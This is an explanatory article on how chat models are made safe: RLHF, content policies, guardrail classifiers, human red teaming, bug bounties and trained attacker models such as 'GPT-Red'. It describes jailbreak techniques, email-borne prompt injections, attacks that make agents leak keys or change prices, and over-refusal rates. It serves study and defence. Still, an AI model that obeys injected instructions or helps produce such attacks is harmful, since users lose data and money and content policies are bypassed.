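# Red teaming, safety retraining and guardrail classifiers in deployed chat models

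## How a chat model is made safe after its main training

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a large language model trained to answer people in conversation. In its main training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes hatred, fraud and dangerous instructions, so the model learns to produce those too. Developers therefore train the model further to help with most requests and refuse some. They then attack it themselves to find inputs that make it break its rules, which is called red teaming, and train it again on the failures. They also add guardrail classifiers, which are separate models that label a prompt or an answer as allowed or forbidden and can block it.

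### From text predictor to assistant

Developers remove some objectionable text from the training data before the main training begins. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a filter that removed inappropriate erotic text. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) explains that the company avoided aggressive filtering because a model that has seen toxic text may do better at tasks such as detecting hate speech, and because such models needed fewer examples in later safety training. With either approach, most of the work of making a model safe happens in post-training, which means all training after the model has learned to predict text.

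OpenAI began GPT-4's post-training by having people write demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give, and training the model to imitate those answers. People then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly an average rater would rank an answer. During reinforcement learning, the chat model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm shifted the chat model towards answers that scored well.

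Meta's figures for Llama 2 give a sense of the quantities. The company stopped collecting written demonstrations at 27,540, having noticed that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own, and moved its effort to comparisons, of which it gathered about 1.4 million. In each comparison an annotator saw two answers to a prompt *x* and chose one. The reward model *r* learns by minimising

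$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where *y_c* is the chosen answer, *y_r* the rejected one, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If both answers score the same, the loss is about 0.69; if the chosen answer leads by 3 points, it falls to about 0.05. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful and still be unsafe.

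Rankings are an imprecise way to teach refusals, so OpenAI added graded rewards. It gave a GPT-4 classifier the chat model's answer and a human-written rubric, and the classifier sorted the answer into classes such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content, or a safe and complete reply. Training then rewarded refusals on prompts known to be harmful and real answers on prompts known to be harmless. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) still names supervised fine-tuning (the imitation stage) and reinforcement learning as the methods Google uses to align its models with its policies.

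### The content policy, and why training leaves gaps

Rubrics and rankings depend on a content policy, the developer's written rules on what the model may and may not help with. Meta's guidelines for Llama 2 covered criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on matters such as medicine and law. Under these guidelines, a good answer dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks, and added information where possible. Meta revised them as new risks came up. Much of the difficulty in writing a policy is separating acceptable from unacceptable requests on the same topic. For example, a parent who asks which cleaning products must never be mixed uses nearly the same words as someone who wants to make the resulting gas. Where the rules don't cover a case, raters use their own judgment. OpenAI traced some of GPT-4's undesired behaviour to prompts for which its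 instructions to raters had been too vague.

A model learns even a clear safety policy only through examples. These cover few of the possible inputs, because a user can put a forbidden request in any language, spread it over many turns or embed it in another task. When Meta measured the effect of safety data on Llama 2, the full set had roughly 100,000 samples, alongside about 900,000 for helpfulness. Meta trained six versions of the model, with amounts of safety data ranging from none to the full set. As the amount rose, the average safety score rose and the worst answers became rarer, while helpfulness held steady. But Meta's own reward models scored the answers to Meta's own test prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence about kinds of input Meta had not anticipated.

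*Jailbroken* (2023) attributes failures of safety training to two causes. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards the model for both helping and refusing, and some inputs favour helping so strongly that the model does not refuse. The second is mismatched generalization. The main training covers far more kinds of text than the safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that because safety training uses limited data, the model tends to learn the particular patterns in that data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for the failures are not well enough understood.

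### Plain requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Some requests ask outright for something the content policy forbids, such as a threatening letter to a neighbour. Post-training works best on these because the training set contains many similar examples.

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get help that the content policy forbids. Meta's annotators worked with types of attack including role play, false premises, misspelling, metaphor and languages other than English. Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 of the company's products by late 2024, concludes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes jailbreaks harder but far from impossible.

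A prompt injection is text, often in a web page, file or email, that makes the model follow instructions it should not trust. The user is usually the victim. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction, and the assistant shows the user a malicious link. Training the model to refuse forbidden requests helps little, because the user asked only for a summary. The model would have to distinguish its user's instructions from the text it is reading, which language models often fail to do. Google therefore uses a separate classifier to check for injected instructions in every page that Chrome's browsing agent sees.

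A chat model can also produce harmful output when no one is attacking it. Microsoft's testers sometimes play an ordinary user who triggers a harmful answer by accident, and they consider this probably worse than the model giving the same answer to someone who worked to get it.

### One failure, followed through the loop

In a hypothetical case, a developer's content policy forbids writing messages that impersonate a bank to obtain passwords, and its model refuses direct requests for them. During a red-team exercise, a tester finds that the model will write one if the request is inside a long piece of fiction. She saves the conversation and notes the type of harm and how serious she thinks it is.

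A person or a model with a rubric then grades the answer. A story in which a character receives a suspicious message may be harmless, but a polished message that a fraudster could send as written breaks the policy regardless of the text around it. The grader decides that this answer breaks the policy.

The developer turns the failure into training data. It writes a better answer, which continues the story without a usable message, and pairs it with the bad answer as chosen and rejected. It produces variants with other companies, languages and literary forms. It also adds similar but harmless requests, such as one for a leaflet that warns customers about scams, and marks the full answer as the right one. Without these, the model could end up refusing anything that mentions a bank. For GPT-4, OpenAI used its models to rewrite forbidden prompts into ones that were as similar as possible but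 asked for nothing forbidden, and checked that GPT-4 did not refuse them. Further safety training on failures from red teaming or from use is called re-alignment.

Retraining and rechecking a large model takes time, and people may already be using the product. In the meantime, the developer adds the new examples to the training set of a guardrail classifier, or lowers the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a message. The model still tends to write the fraudulent message, but the classifier blocks it before it reaches the user.

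Testers give the retrained model the original conversation, variants held out of the training set, new prompts of their own, and a set of harmless requests. The held-out variants are the most informative because a model can learn to refuse one conversation and little else. After release, users supply wordings that no tester tried. OpenAI drew most of the prompts for GPT-4's rubric training from live traffic, with users' consent, and Google monitors its products through automated systems, human review and user feedback. New failures go back to the graders and the process repeats, which Microsoft's team calls a break-fix cycle.

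Safety training changes what the model tends to do in every product that uses it. OpenAI notes that this reduces the need for monitoring and classifiers, but also that the right behaviour can depend on the setting. A death threat is unacceptable in a chatbot for children and may be fine in a crime story. A developer can fit a classifier to one product's rules and change it in days without touching the model. In its guidance for developers, Google reports that a hate-speech classifier it tuned on only 200 examples reached an F1 score of 0.80, on a scale where 1 means no misses or false alarms. Hate speech is a familiar category, and a classifier for expert chemistry questions could well need more data and more checking. Classifiers also use computing power on every exchange. Some developers limit this with probes (very small classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activations) and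 cascades (in which a lightweight classifier passes only some traffic to one that uses more computing power).

### Counting successes and errors

Suppose the developer in the example tests its system with 200 attack attempts (ten for each of 20 forbidden goals) and 10,000 harmless requests. The counts below are invented.

| What the developer tests | Cases | Errors | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, under attack | 200 attempts | 30 answers break the policy | Attack success rate per attempt: 15% |
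| Classifier, on those harmful answers | 30 answers | 6 not flagged | False negative rate: 20% |
| Model alone, on harmless requests | 10,000 requests | 50 refusals | Over-refusal rate: 0.5% |
| Classifier, on harmless exchanges | 10,000 exchanges | 20 flagged | False positive rate: 0.2% |

With the classifier on, 6 of the 200 attempts (3%) succeed. The attack success rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per attempt or per goal. The 30 successes against the model alone give a rate of 15% per attempt, but if they fall on 12 of the 20 goals, the rate per goal is 60%.

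The measured attack success rate also depends on the evaluator. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same model answers to eight automated evaluators from earlier studies. For 520 answers from one small open model under one attack, the success rate per attempt was 1.9% according to one evaluator and 7.7% according to another. A human annotator put it at 5.0%, but this is only a reference point because it comes from one person's labels. Part of the gap between evaluators came from errors, such as flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. The rest came from different definitions of harm, since some evaluators count any answer that is not a refusal, while others count only answers that could plausibly hurt someone. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harmfulness.

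Even a small percentage of false positives becomes a burden when a model handles many exchanges. At one million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, the classifier in the table would catch about 80 harmful exchanges and flag about 2,000 harmless ones. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful exchanges. The errors also affect some users more than others. Google warns that safety classifiers can be too sensitive to words for groups that are often targets of abuse.

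The measured rate of over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, also depends on the test set. Meta found that Llama 2 wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts even with all the safety data in training. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as one about a sweet called Christmas Crack. On both sets, the rate rose as Meta added safety data.

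### History: 2022 and 2023

Researchers developed the parts of the loop over about eighteen months. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one language model write test questions for a DeepMind chatbot and used a classifier to pick out offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Training the attacking model by reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the same word. The team recommended using the method alongside manual testing. Later that year Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, reported 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on models at Anthropic. At each turn the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, so the attacks also provided training data for a model that scores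 harmlessness. Larger chat models were harder to attack than smaller ones only if Anthropic had trained them using that score.

In 2023 companies began using red teaming on their products. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe GPT-4 and reported that the finished model responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but said that jailbreaks were still possible. For Llama 2, Meta used over 350 testers in repeated rounds and fed their findings back into training. On the smallest model, the number of successful attack prompts per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45, though this may be partly because testers ran out of ideas. Meta also retried old attacks on each new version, and on average about 90% of the prompts that had worked before now failed.

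## Red teaming by people

As with Llama 2, a fall in the number of successful attacks doesn't by itself prove that a model has become safer. The meaning of the count depends on who the testers were, which version of the system they attacked, what they were trying to get from it, and how the developer graded the answers.

### Choosing the threat and the system

Red teams first choose which threats to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise them to start from damage that could happen in the real world and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it. The choice also depends on what the model can do. A large model may be able to read a harmful request in an encoded form, while a small model can't, so testing the small one for this attack wastes effort. The product matters too, because a model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model in a creative-writing tool.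 The developer also decides whom the testers should imitate, such as a fraudster, a chemistry student or someone who never meant to cause harm. If the campaign finds little, the developer still doesn't know much about the threats and types of people it left out.

Developers often keep training a model while outside testers work on it. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro worked on a similar earlier version of the model. Google's staff also used an earlier version for their full set of tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. They then compared its capabilities with those of the final version, found no material change, and ran limited extra tests on the final version. This is good evidence that the final model is about as capable as the earlier one. It is weaker evidence about refusals,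 because a late round of training can change a model's response to a particular attack without changing its capability scores.

The developer also decides whether the guardrail classifiers are on during testing. If testers get forbidden help with the classifiers off, the model's refusal training has a gap, though a classifier might still have blocked the answer. If they get it with the classifiers on, a user could have got the same help. If they fail with the classifiers on, the result is harder to interpret, because a classifier may have blocked an answer that the model would have given. To find out how much a model knows, developers also give testers a helpful-only version, trained to be useful but not to refuse.

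OpenAI used several of these arrangements for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the outside tests in the table.

| Testers | System they tested | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, classifiers off | Measure biological knowledge and skill | 57.8% on a virology troubleshooting test, the highest score SecureBio had seen |
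| SecureBio | A version with safeguards | Check refusals of harmful and harmless biology requests | Refused 82.9% of harmful requests, allowed 95.3% of harmless ones |
| Irregular, a security company | The model in an environment without internet access | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, with no success against fully hardened targets |
| Four private red-teaming firms | The model with safeguards, plus feedback on which stage blocked an attempt | Find jailbreaks that obtain forbidden help | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

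The virology score measures knowledge that users of the released product may never reach, because classifiers screen biology questions. The refusal figures are closer to what a user would experience, and they show a trade-off. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 66.2% of the harmful requests but allowed 99% of the harmless ones. But both figures come from a benchmark, and someone who rewrites a request after each refusal could succeed more often than a benchmark prompt does.

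### In-house teams: Microsoft's 100 products

A developer's own staff usually have the most access. OpenAI's red teamers could read both the internal policies behind Astra's safeguards and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Outsiders cannot see either through the product.

Microsoft set up its red team in 2018 to look for conventional security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases from the more than 80 operations the team had run by October 2024. In one, testers found an outdated component in a service that used AI to process video, through which an attacker could have reached internal resources. The flaw lay outside the model, so safety training would not have helped. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. In another case, a model that accepts text and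 images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the request arrived inside an image.

The testers also built an automated scam from readily available parts. They jailbroke a model, gave it a list of persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech software so it could talk to a victim.

Two of the cases involved no attacker. In one, testers played users who had lost a loved one or were thinking about harming themselves. Microsoft is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. In the other, testers asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people by hand, because a single picture of a female secretary would not be enough to show bias.

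The team concludes that simple attacks written by hand often work as well as attacks computed from a model's internals, which most commercial products don't expose. It also distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark puts the same questions to many models, which makes them easy to compare, but it covers only harms that someone has already thought of. Red teamers can find harms that no benchmark covers, but each finding takes more work, and one harmful answer doesn't show how often the model would give it. Microsoft's testers use automated tools to repeat attacks and estimate that rate.

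Testing in other languages needs people who know the culture as well as the language. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, the models' refusals held up surprisingly well, although Microsoft had post-trained them only in English. The team doesn't yet know whether this holds for languages with less training text. It also warns that testers see a lot of disturbing material and need to be able to step away from it.

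The team selected the five cases and reported them without counts of attempts or failures. They are useful for deciding where to look, but not for estimating how common each kind of failure is.

### Outside experts, governments and the public

Testers at hired red-teaming firms did not build the system, but they may know it well. The four firms that tested Astra had worked on earlier OpenAI launches, which gave them time to learn the company's policies and refine their methods. Experience makes testers faster, but it may also lead them to start with the attacks that broke the previous model, which the developer has had the most time to train against.

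Domain experts can judge whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could grade simple matters such as hate speech well enough, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN weapons, where the team used specialists. SecureBio had the same difficulty with Astra, one of whose answers earned full credit on both criteria of a biosecurity test. SecureBio's expert reviewers saw possible problems with the answer's efficiency and reliability, and could not say whether it was feasible.

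An expert also gets more out of a model than a novice, because an expert notices its mistakes. The outside testers who ran chemical and biological scenarios on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model might save technically trained people time, while people with less training gained little and were sometimes worse off. A campaign staffed only by experts could therefore overstate the danger from novices.

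Government institutes can test several companies' models and don't sell a competing product. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), a second-hand summary of an OpenAI announcement, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user, which helped the center understand how the system was built. The center later attacked the released version and found new vulnerabilities. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single strategy that obtained forbidden cybersecurity help on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in long conversations in which the model used tools. OpenAI had chosen the queries, so the developer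 still set part of the test.

A paid public bounty draws on the widest range of people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants in Anthropic's first bounty for universal jailbreaks included professors, experienced red-teaming contractors and newcomers. They tried role play, requests that escalated over many turns, disguised text and images. Some used other language models to help them. Such variety is hard to get from a small team. But participants choose how long to keep trying, and they have little reason to continue once they have earned the reward.

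### Recording and grading attempts

Testers need to record enough for someone else to repeat the attack. Microsoft's team records the system tested, the kind of person the tester was imitating, the techniques used, the weakness exposed and the likely harm. OpenAI asks outside firms to submit the whole sequence of an attack so its staff can reproduce and fix the failure. Even with a full record, the same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next, because a chat model's output is partly random.

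Grading is harder when the same information has good and bad uses. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, handles such cases. Before testing starts, the company lists eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate, and writes its scoring rules. Graders score the request before they see the answer, so that a harmless answer doesn't make the request look innocent or a dangerous one make it look malicious.

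The graders then ask what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. A user who got an explanation still has to write the program and find a target, while one who got a working program needs only the target. The graders score the conversation as a whole, so they treat three partial answers that add up to a working tool the same as the complete tool. The two scores together give the severity of the finding. A working scanner for security flaws is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a victim. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, which matters because most people who ask about security are developers, students and defenders.

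A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in normal use, but only 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. OpenAI takes this loss into account when it rates jailbreaks of Astra. An evaluator that counts every non-refusal as a successful jailbreak misses it.

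### Gemini 3 Pro: help beyond a web search

Google used CBRN scenarios to test whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached a capability level at which it would give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional harm. This is different from measuring an attack success rate. Much of what a chat model can tell such people is already on the internet, so the test has to count only the help the model adds beyond that.

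Experts in each domain write a detailed scenario and divide it into stages. Each stage has a short summary of what someone could find using only the internet. The experts then question the model and try to extract information that would help a particular kind of attacker more than that summary would.

A harmless analogy is a plan to forge an old painting, with stages for finding a canvas, mixing the pigments and ageing the surface. A list of historical pigments would help the forger little, because a web search gives the same list, but a correct explanation of why a particular mixture had cracked and how to fix it could help a lot. Dividing the plan into stages also shows which ones the advice helps with. This matters because a forger who gets excellent advice on canvas and none on ageing still can't produce a convincing forgery.

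Google DeepMind reports that the model offered minimal benefit over the web in all four domains. In the biological, chemical and radiological scenarios, the model mostly saved time by gathering public information, and its answers lacked practical detail or correct sequences of steps. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and practical but contained little new information. Outside testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second of four levels, and judged its answers too incomplete to help significantly.

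These conclusions rest heavily on the web summaries. A summary that leaves out something easy to find makes the model look more dangerous, and one written by an expert searcher may contain more than a novice would find. Google's judgment that time savings did not add enough expected harm is also debatable, because an attacker who would have given up after a month of reading might finish if the reading took a week.

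Google DeepMind gives the results in words and does not say how many experts took part or how many scenarios they tried, so a reader can't tell how many experts agreed on "minimal". The company acknowledges that tests of a model's answers are an uncertain guide to real harm, especially where success depends on practical laboratory skill. It therefore also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with help from language models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a control group had only the internet.

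### Anthropic's bounty: one strategy for eight questions

Participants in Anthropic's bounties look for universal jailbreaks while the model's classifiers are on. Sharma and colleagues justify this goal on the grounds that making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't check whether the advice for each step is right. To be of real use, a jailbreak therefore has to get detailed, reliable answers to most of the questions that come up. An attack that gets one answer and then fails is much less dangerous.

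For the first bounty, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. Anthropic gave them ten CBRN questions and offered up to $15,000 for a report. Later campaigns used eight questions and raised the top reward to between $25,000 and $35,000.

Grading starts with a helpful-only model's answer to each question, which shows how much detail an attacker could get if there were no safeguards. A language model turns the key information in those answers into rubrics, which list the points a useful answer would contain. Another language model then checks the answers produced by a participant's attack against the rubrics. An answer counts as a success if it scores at least half as high as the helpful-only model's answer. An attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions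 is a high-risk vulnerability.

If the helpful-only model scores 10 on every question, an attack that scores 5 on six questions and 0 on the other two is high-risk, with a total of 30. An attack that scores 10 on five questions and 4 on the other three is not, although its total is 62. The rule gives weight to breadth, in line with Anthropic's view of the threat, but an attacker who needed only those five answers would prefer the second attack. Anthropic also reports whether any single attack succeeded on all eight questions.

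The choice of questions strongly affects the results. In the first bounty, more than 30 reports contained a successful answer to the easiest of the ten questions, while only four contained one to the hardest. A developer could make its system look stronger or weaker by changing the mix of easy and hard questions, so Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a real attacker would need to answer.

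Rubrics let a language model grade technical answers by comparing them with a reference, but participants learned to exploit the rubrics. In many of the best reports from the first bounty, participants had reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or drawn out very long answers that happened to mention enough of the rubric's points. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. The payment rule may also have concealed danger, since participants got the full reward for half the detail and had no reason to look for more. Anthropic later added a bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail.

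One report in the first bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged the answer, and did not count this as a classifier failure. But a real user would still have received the text, and testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

Anthropic estimates that participants in the first bounty spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It based the estimate on usage logs and adjusted it using participants' own reports of their hours, which may be too high. Participants attacked an unusually strict system whose classifiers would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so its resistance to attack does not show how well a usable product would resist.

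To compare later systems, Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries participants sent. They exclude participants if the classifiers refused 5% or less of their queries, since these people may have been using the free access for other purposes. Participants found one vulnerability in about 198,000 queries to the newest system and two in 226,000 to an earlier one, so one more in the newest system would have made it look worse. Between those campaigns, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards, and gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practise on.

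Who takes part in red teaming can matter more than how many queries they send. In the bounty for one of these systems, no attack got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Experts outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks for the same system, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the realistic aim of security is to make an attack take more resources than it is worth. A bounty can give a rough idea of the resources its participants would need, but a well-funded team may find an attack much easier.

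### What developers publish

Anthropic's papers give enough detail for readers to find these weaknesses. Other developers publish less. According to the newsletter thezvi, the 14-page model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon reports that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Without the thresholds or the number of attempts and failures, readers learn only that Google decided to release the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer and has sections on independent testing and on how the company rates jailbreaks, but many of its scores are still impossible to interpret, according to the newsletter.

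OpenAI says the four private firms that tested Astra combined human experts with automated tools and could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. This makes their failure to find a qualifying jailbreak more impressive than the same result from ordinary users. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of people, hours or attempts, and its own automated searches did find new jailbreaks, which it then added defences against.

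OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on Astra's safeguards because some of the details could help attackers. That is a good reason for developers to withhold successful prompts and the exact workings of a classifier. It is a much less convincing reason to withhold the number of testers and the hours they worked, which readers need to judge whether a defence held because it was strong or because the test was short.

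## Red teaming by attacker models

A developer that releases several models a year would struggle to repeat a bounty like Anthropic's for every version and type of attack. Google DeepMind (2025) says it built an automated system to attack Gemini partly because searching for prompt injections by hand is slow and inefficient, especially when models change quickly.

Developers also train models on attacks, and they need more attacks than people can write. A model trained on a fixed set soon memorises the patterns in it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for training sets drawn from human testers, prompted language models and real use. These sets are small, so the model learns to resist the attacks in them but remains vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are developed against a known defence by studying its responses. An attacker model can keep writing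 new attacks as its target improves.

### Prompted, querying and trained attackers

The simplest attacker model is a general language model that the developer instructs to pursue a goal, such as making an assistant reveal a password. It writes attacks without receiving feedback on whether they worked. The developer can ask for a hundred attacks and keep the best, but the model can't use the results of earlier attacks to improve later ones.

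A querying attacker uses the target's response to each attempt to revise the next one, as a human red-teamer does. The attacker's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same, so any information it gathers about the target is lost when the session ends.

A trained attacker is a model that has gone through reinforcement learning on attack tasks, which makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. Perez and colleagues trained one in 2022, though with a narrow goal and a single chatbot as the target.

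Wallace and colleagues measured how much querying the target helps an attacker. Their attacker was a helpful-only OpenAI model with no special training in red teaming, and the target was a model from the GPT-5 series. In each task, the target was given an instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker tried to make it break that instruction with a lower-priority message. OpenAI calls this a direct prompt injection because the attack comes from the user and not from a web page or file. The attacker either wrote a number of independent attacks or made the same number of attempts in sequence, seeing the result of each. The share of tasks on which at least one attempt worked rose with the number of attempts in both conditions, and it rose higher when the attacker could see the results, especially when it had many attempts.

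Wallace and colleagues also compared how well the three kinds of attacker prepare a model to defend itself. They trained a small GPT-5-series model against a prompted attacker, a querying attacker, and an attacker that learned during the exercise. On prompt injections held out of training, the model that had faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This method also took the most compute, since the developer has to train two models and run the target many times for each attack.

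### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is a trained attacker on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, through self-play, in which GPT-Red attacks other models while they learn to resist it.

OpenAI adapted most of the tasks from ordinary exercises it already used to train its models. In these, the defender browses the web, reads email and calendars, calls a developer's functions or edits code, and OpenAI adds a place where an attacker can insert text. This gives GPT-Red a wide range of realistic tasks, which grows whenever OpenAI adds exercises for its other models.

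Suppose a defender model has to write a market report from search results. The training system picks one of the results to hold the attack and sets a goal, such as making the defender send a simulated access key to an outside address. GPT-Red receives the user's request and the original text of that search result. It writes an attack and submits it to a tool, which runs the defender with the attack in place and reports what the defender did. Often the tool also returns the probabilities the defender gave to the words it wrote, and comments from language models acting as judges. GPT-Red can revise the attack and try again until it stops on its own or runs out of time.

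The training system then discards the trial runs and checks whether the final attack is valid. If it is, the system inserts it and the defender continues the report. Finally, the system scores the attacker and the defender, and the training algorithm updates both.

The validity check keeps the exercise close to a real attack. Someone who owns a web page controls its text, but not the user's instructions to the assistant or the search tool that fetches the page. GPT-Red may therefore change only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require it to match the tool's normal format. Programs and language models enforce these rules, and an attack that breaks them gets no reward, even if it worked. Wallace and colleagues consider the checks highly effective, but base this on a qualitative assessment. GPT-Red still has more information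 than most real attackers, few of whom can read a full record of what the defender did or the probabilities the defender assigns to its words.

GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. Without the requirement to finish the task, the defender could resist attacks by refusing to read any search results. For direct prompt injections, where a program can check whether the defender broke its instruction, one side's success often counts as the other's failure.

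In smaller experiments with this method, the attack success rate rose and fell during training. The attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker had to find another. The attacks became more complex over time. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker had kept its old skills while learning new ones. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good mainly at beating that defender and did worse against other models.

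In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The team therefore added more defenders, including some that were very robust to particular types of attack, so that no single strategy would beat them all and GPT-Red had to look for the weaknesses of each. To test whether this worked, the team trained an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights, then took the attacks that had succeeded on one defender and tried them on the other eight. Some failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored its attacks to individual models.

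OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 production models, and says this is the largest documented safety training run. It mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would still follow instructions and report honestly. Few organisations could afford to repeat the run, so almost all the evidence about attackers trained at this scale comes from OpenAI. The company had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train its production models since GPT-5.2, and used GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6.

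### GPT-Red compared with people and GPT-5.5

To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. These had different goals and settings from GPT-Red's training tasks. In each scenario, the team removed the human competitor's attack and had a model write a new one against GPT-5.1.

When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without querying the target, its attacks succeeded about as often on average as those of the human competitors. It did much better when it could query the target. GPT-Red had the highest average success rate, far above that of the human competitors. It tended to make more queries than GPT-5.5, but it also succeeded more often after the same number of queries, so its training had improved the attacks themselves.

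The competition had already set the attacker's goal and where the text would go. Much of a human tester's work is finding such openings, as Microsoft's testers did when they found the outdated component in a video service. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not make GPT-Red better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it never considered. The comparison is stronger evidence that developers can use a model to test known types of attack than that they can do without human testers. Google also still has specialised teams of people simulate attacks on Workspace, its office software, as part of a continuing search for new kinds of prompt injection.

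In a different test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker could choose which of ten tasks to work on next and apply what it had learned from the others. Over three runs each, the two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a gap that appears mainly on hard tasks matters to a developer whose models already resist the easy attacks.

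GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, but not the exact details of the agent's model or setup. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. This was a single system with little at stake, but it shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a live product.

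### Jailbreaks and the rubric reward

Nearly all of these results concern prompt injection, which is relatively easy to score because the defender either sent the access key or didn't. A jailbreak's success depends on how much harm the answer could do, which the grader has to judge from the text.

OpenAI built separate training tasks for jailbreaks. GPT-Red receives a conversation with a user and tries to steer it towards forbidden help, either in one message or over several turns. For example, it might turn a conversation about fixing a bug into a request for malicious software. A rubric scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible for that request. GPT-Red is trained to raise this score, while the defender is trained to lower it by refusing or by helping with the safe part of the request.

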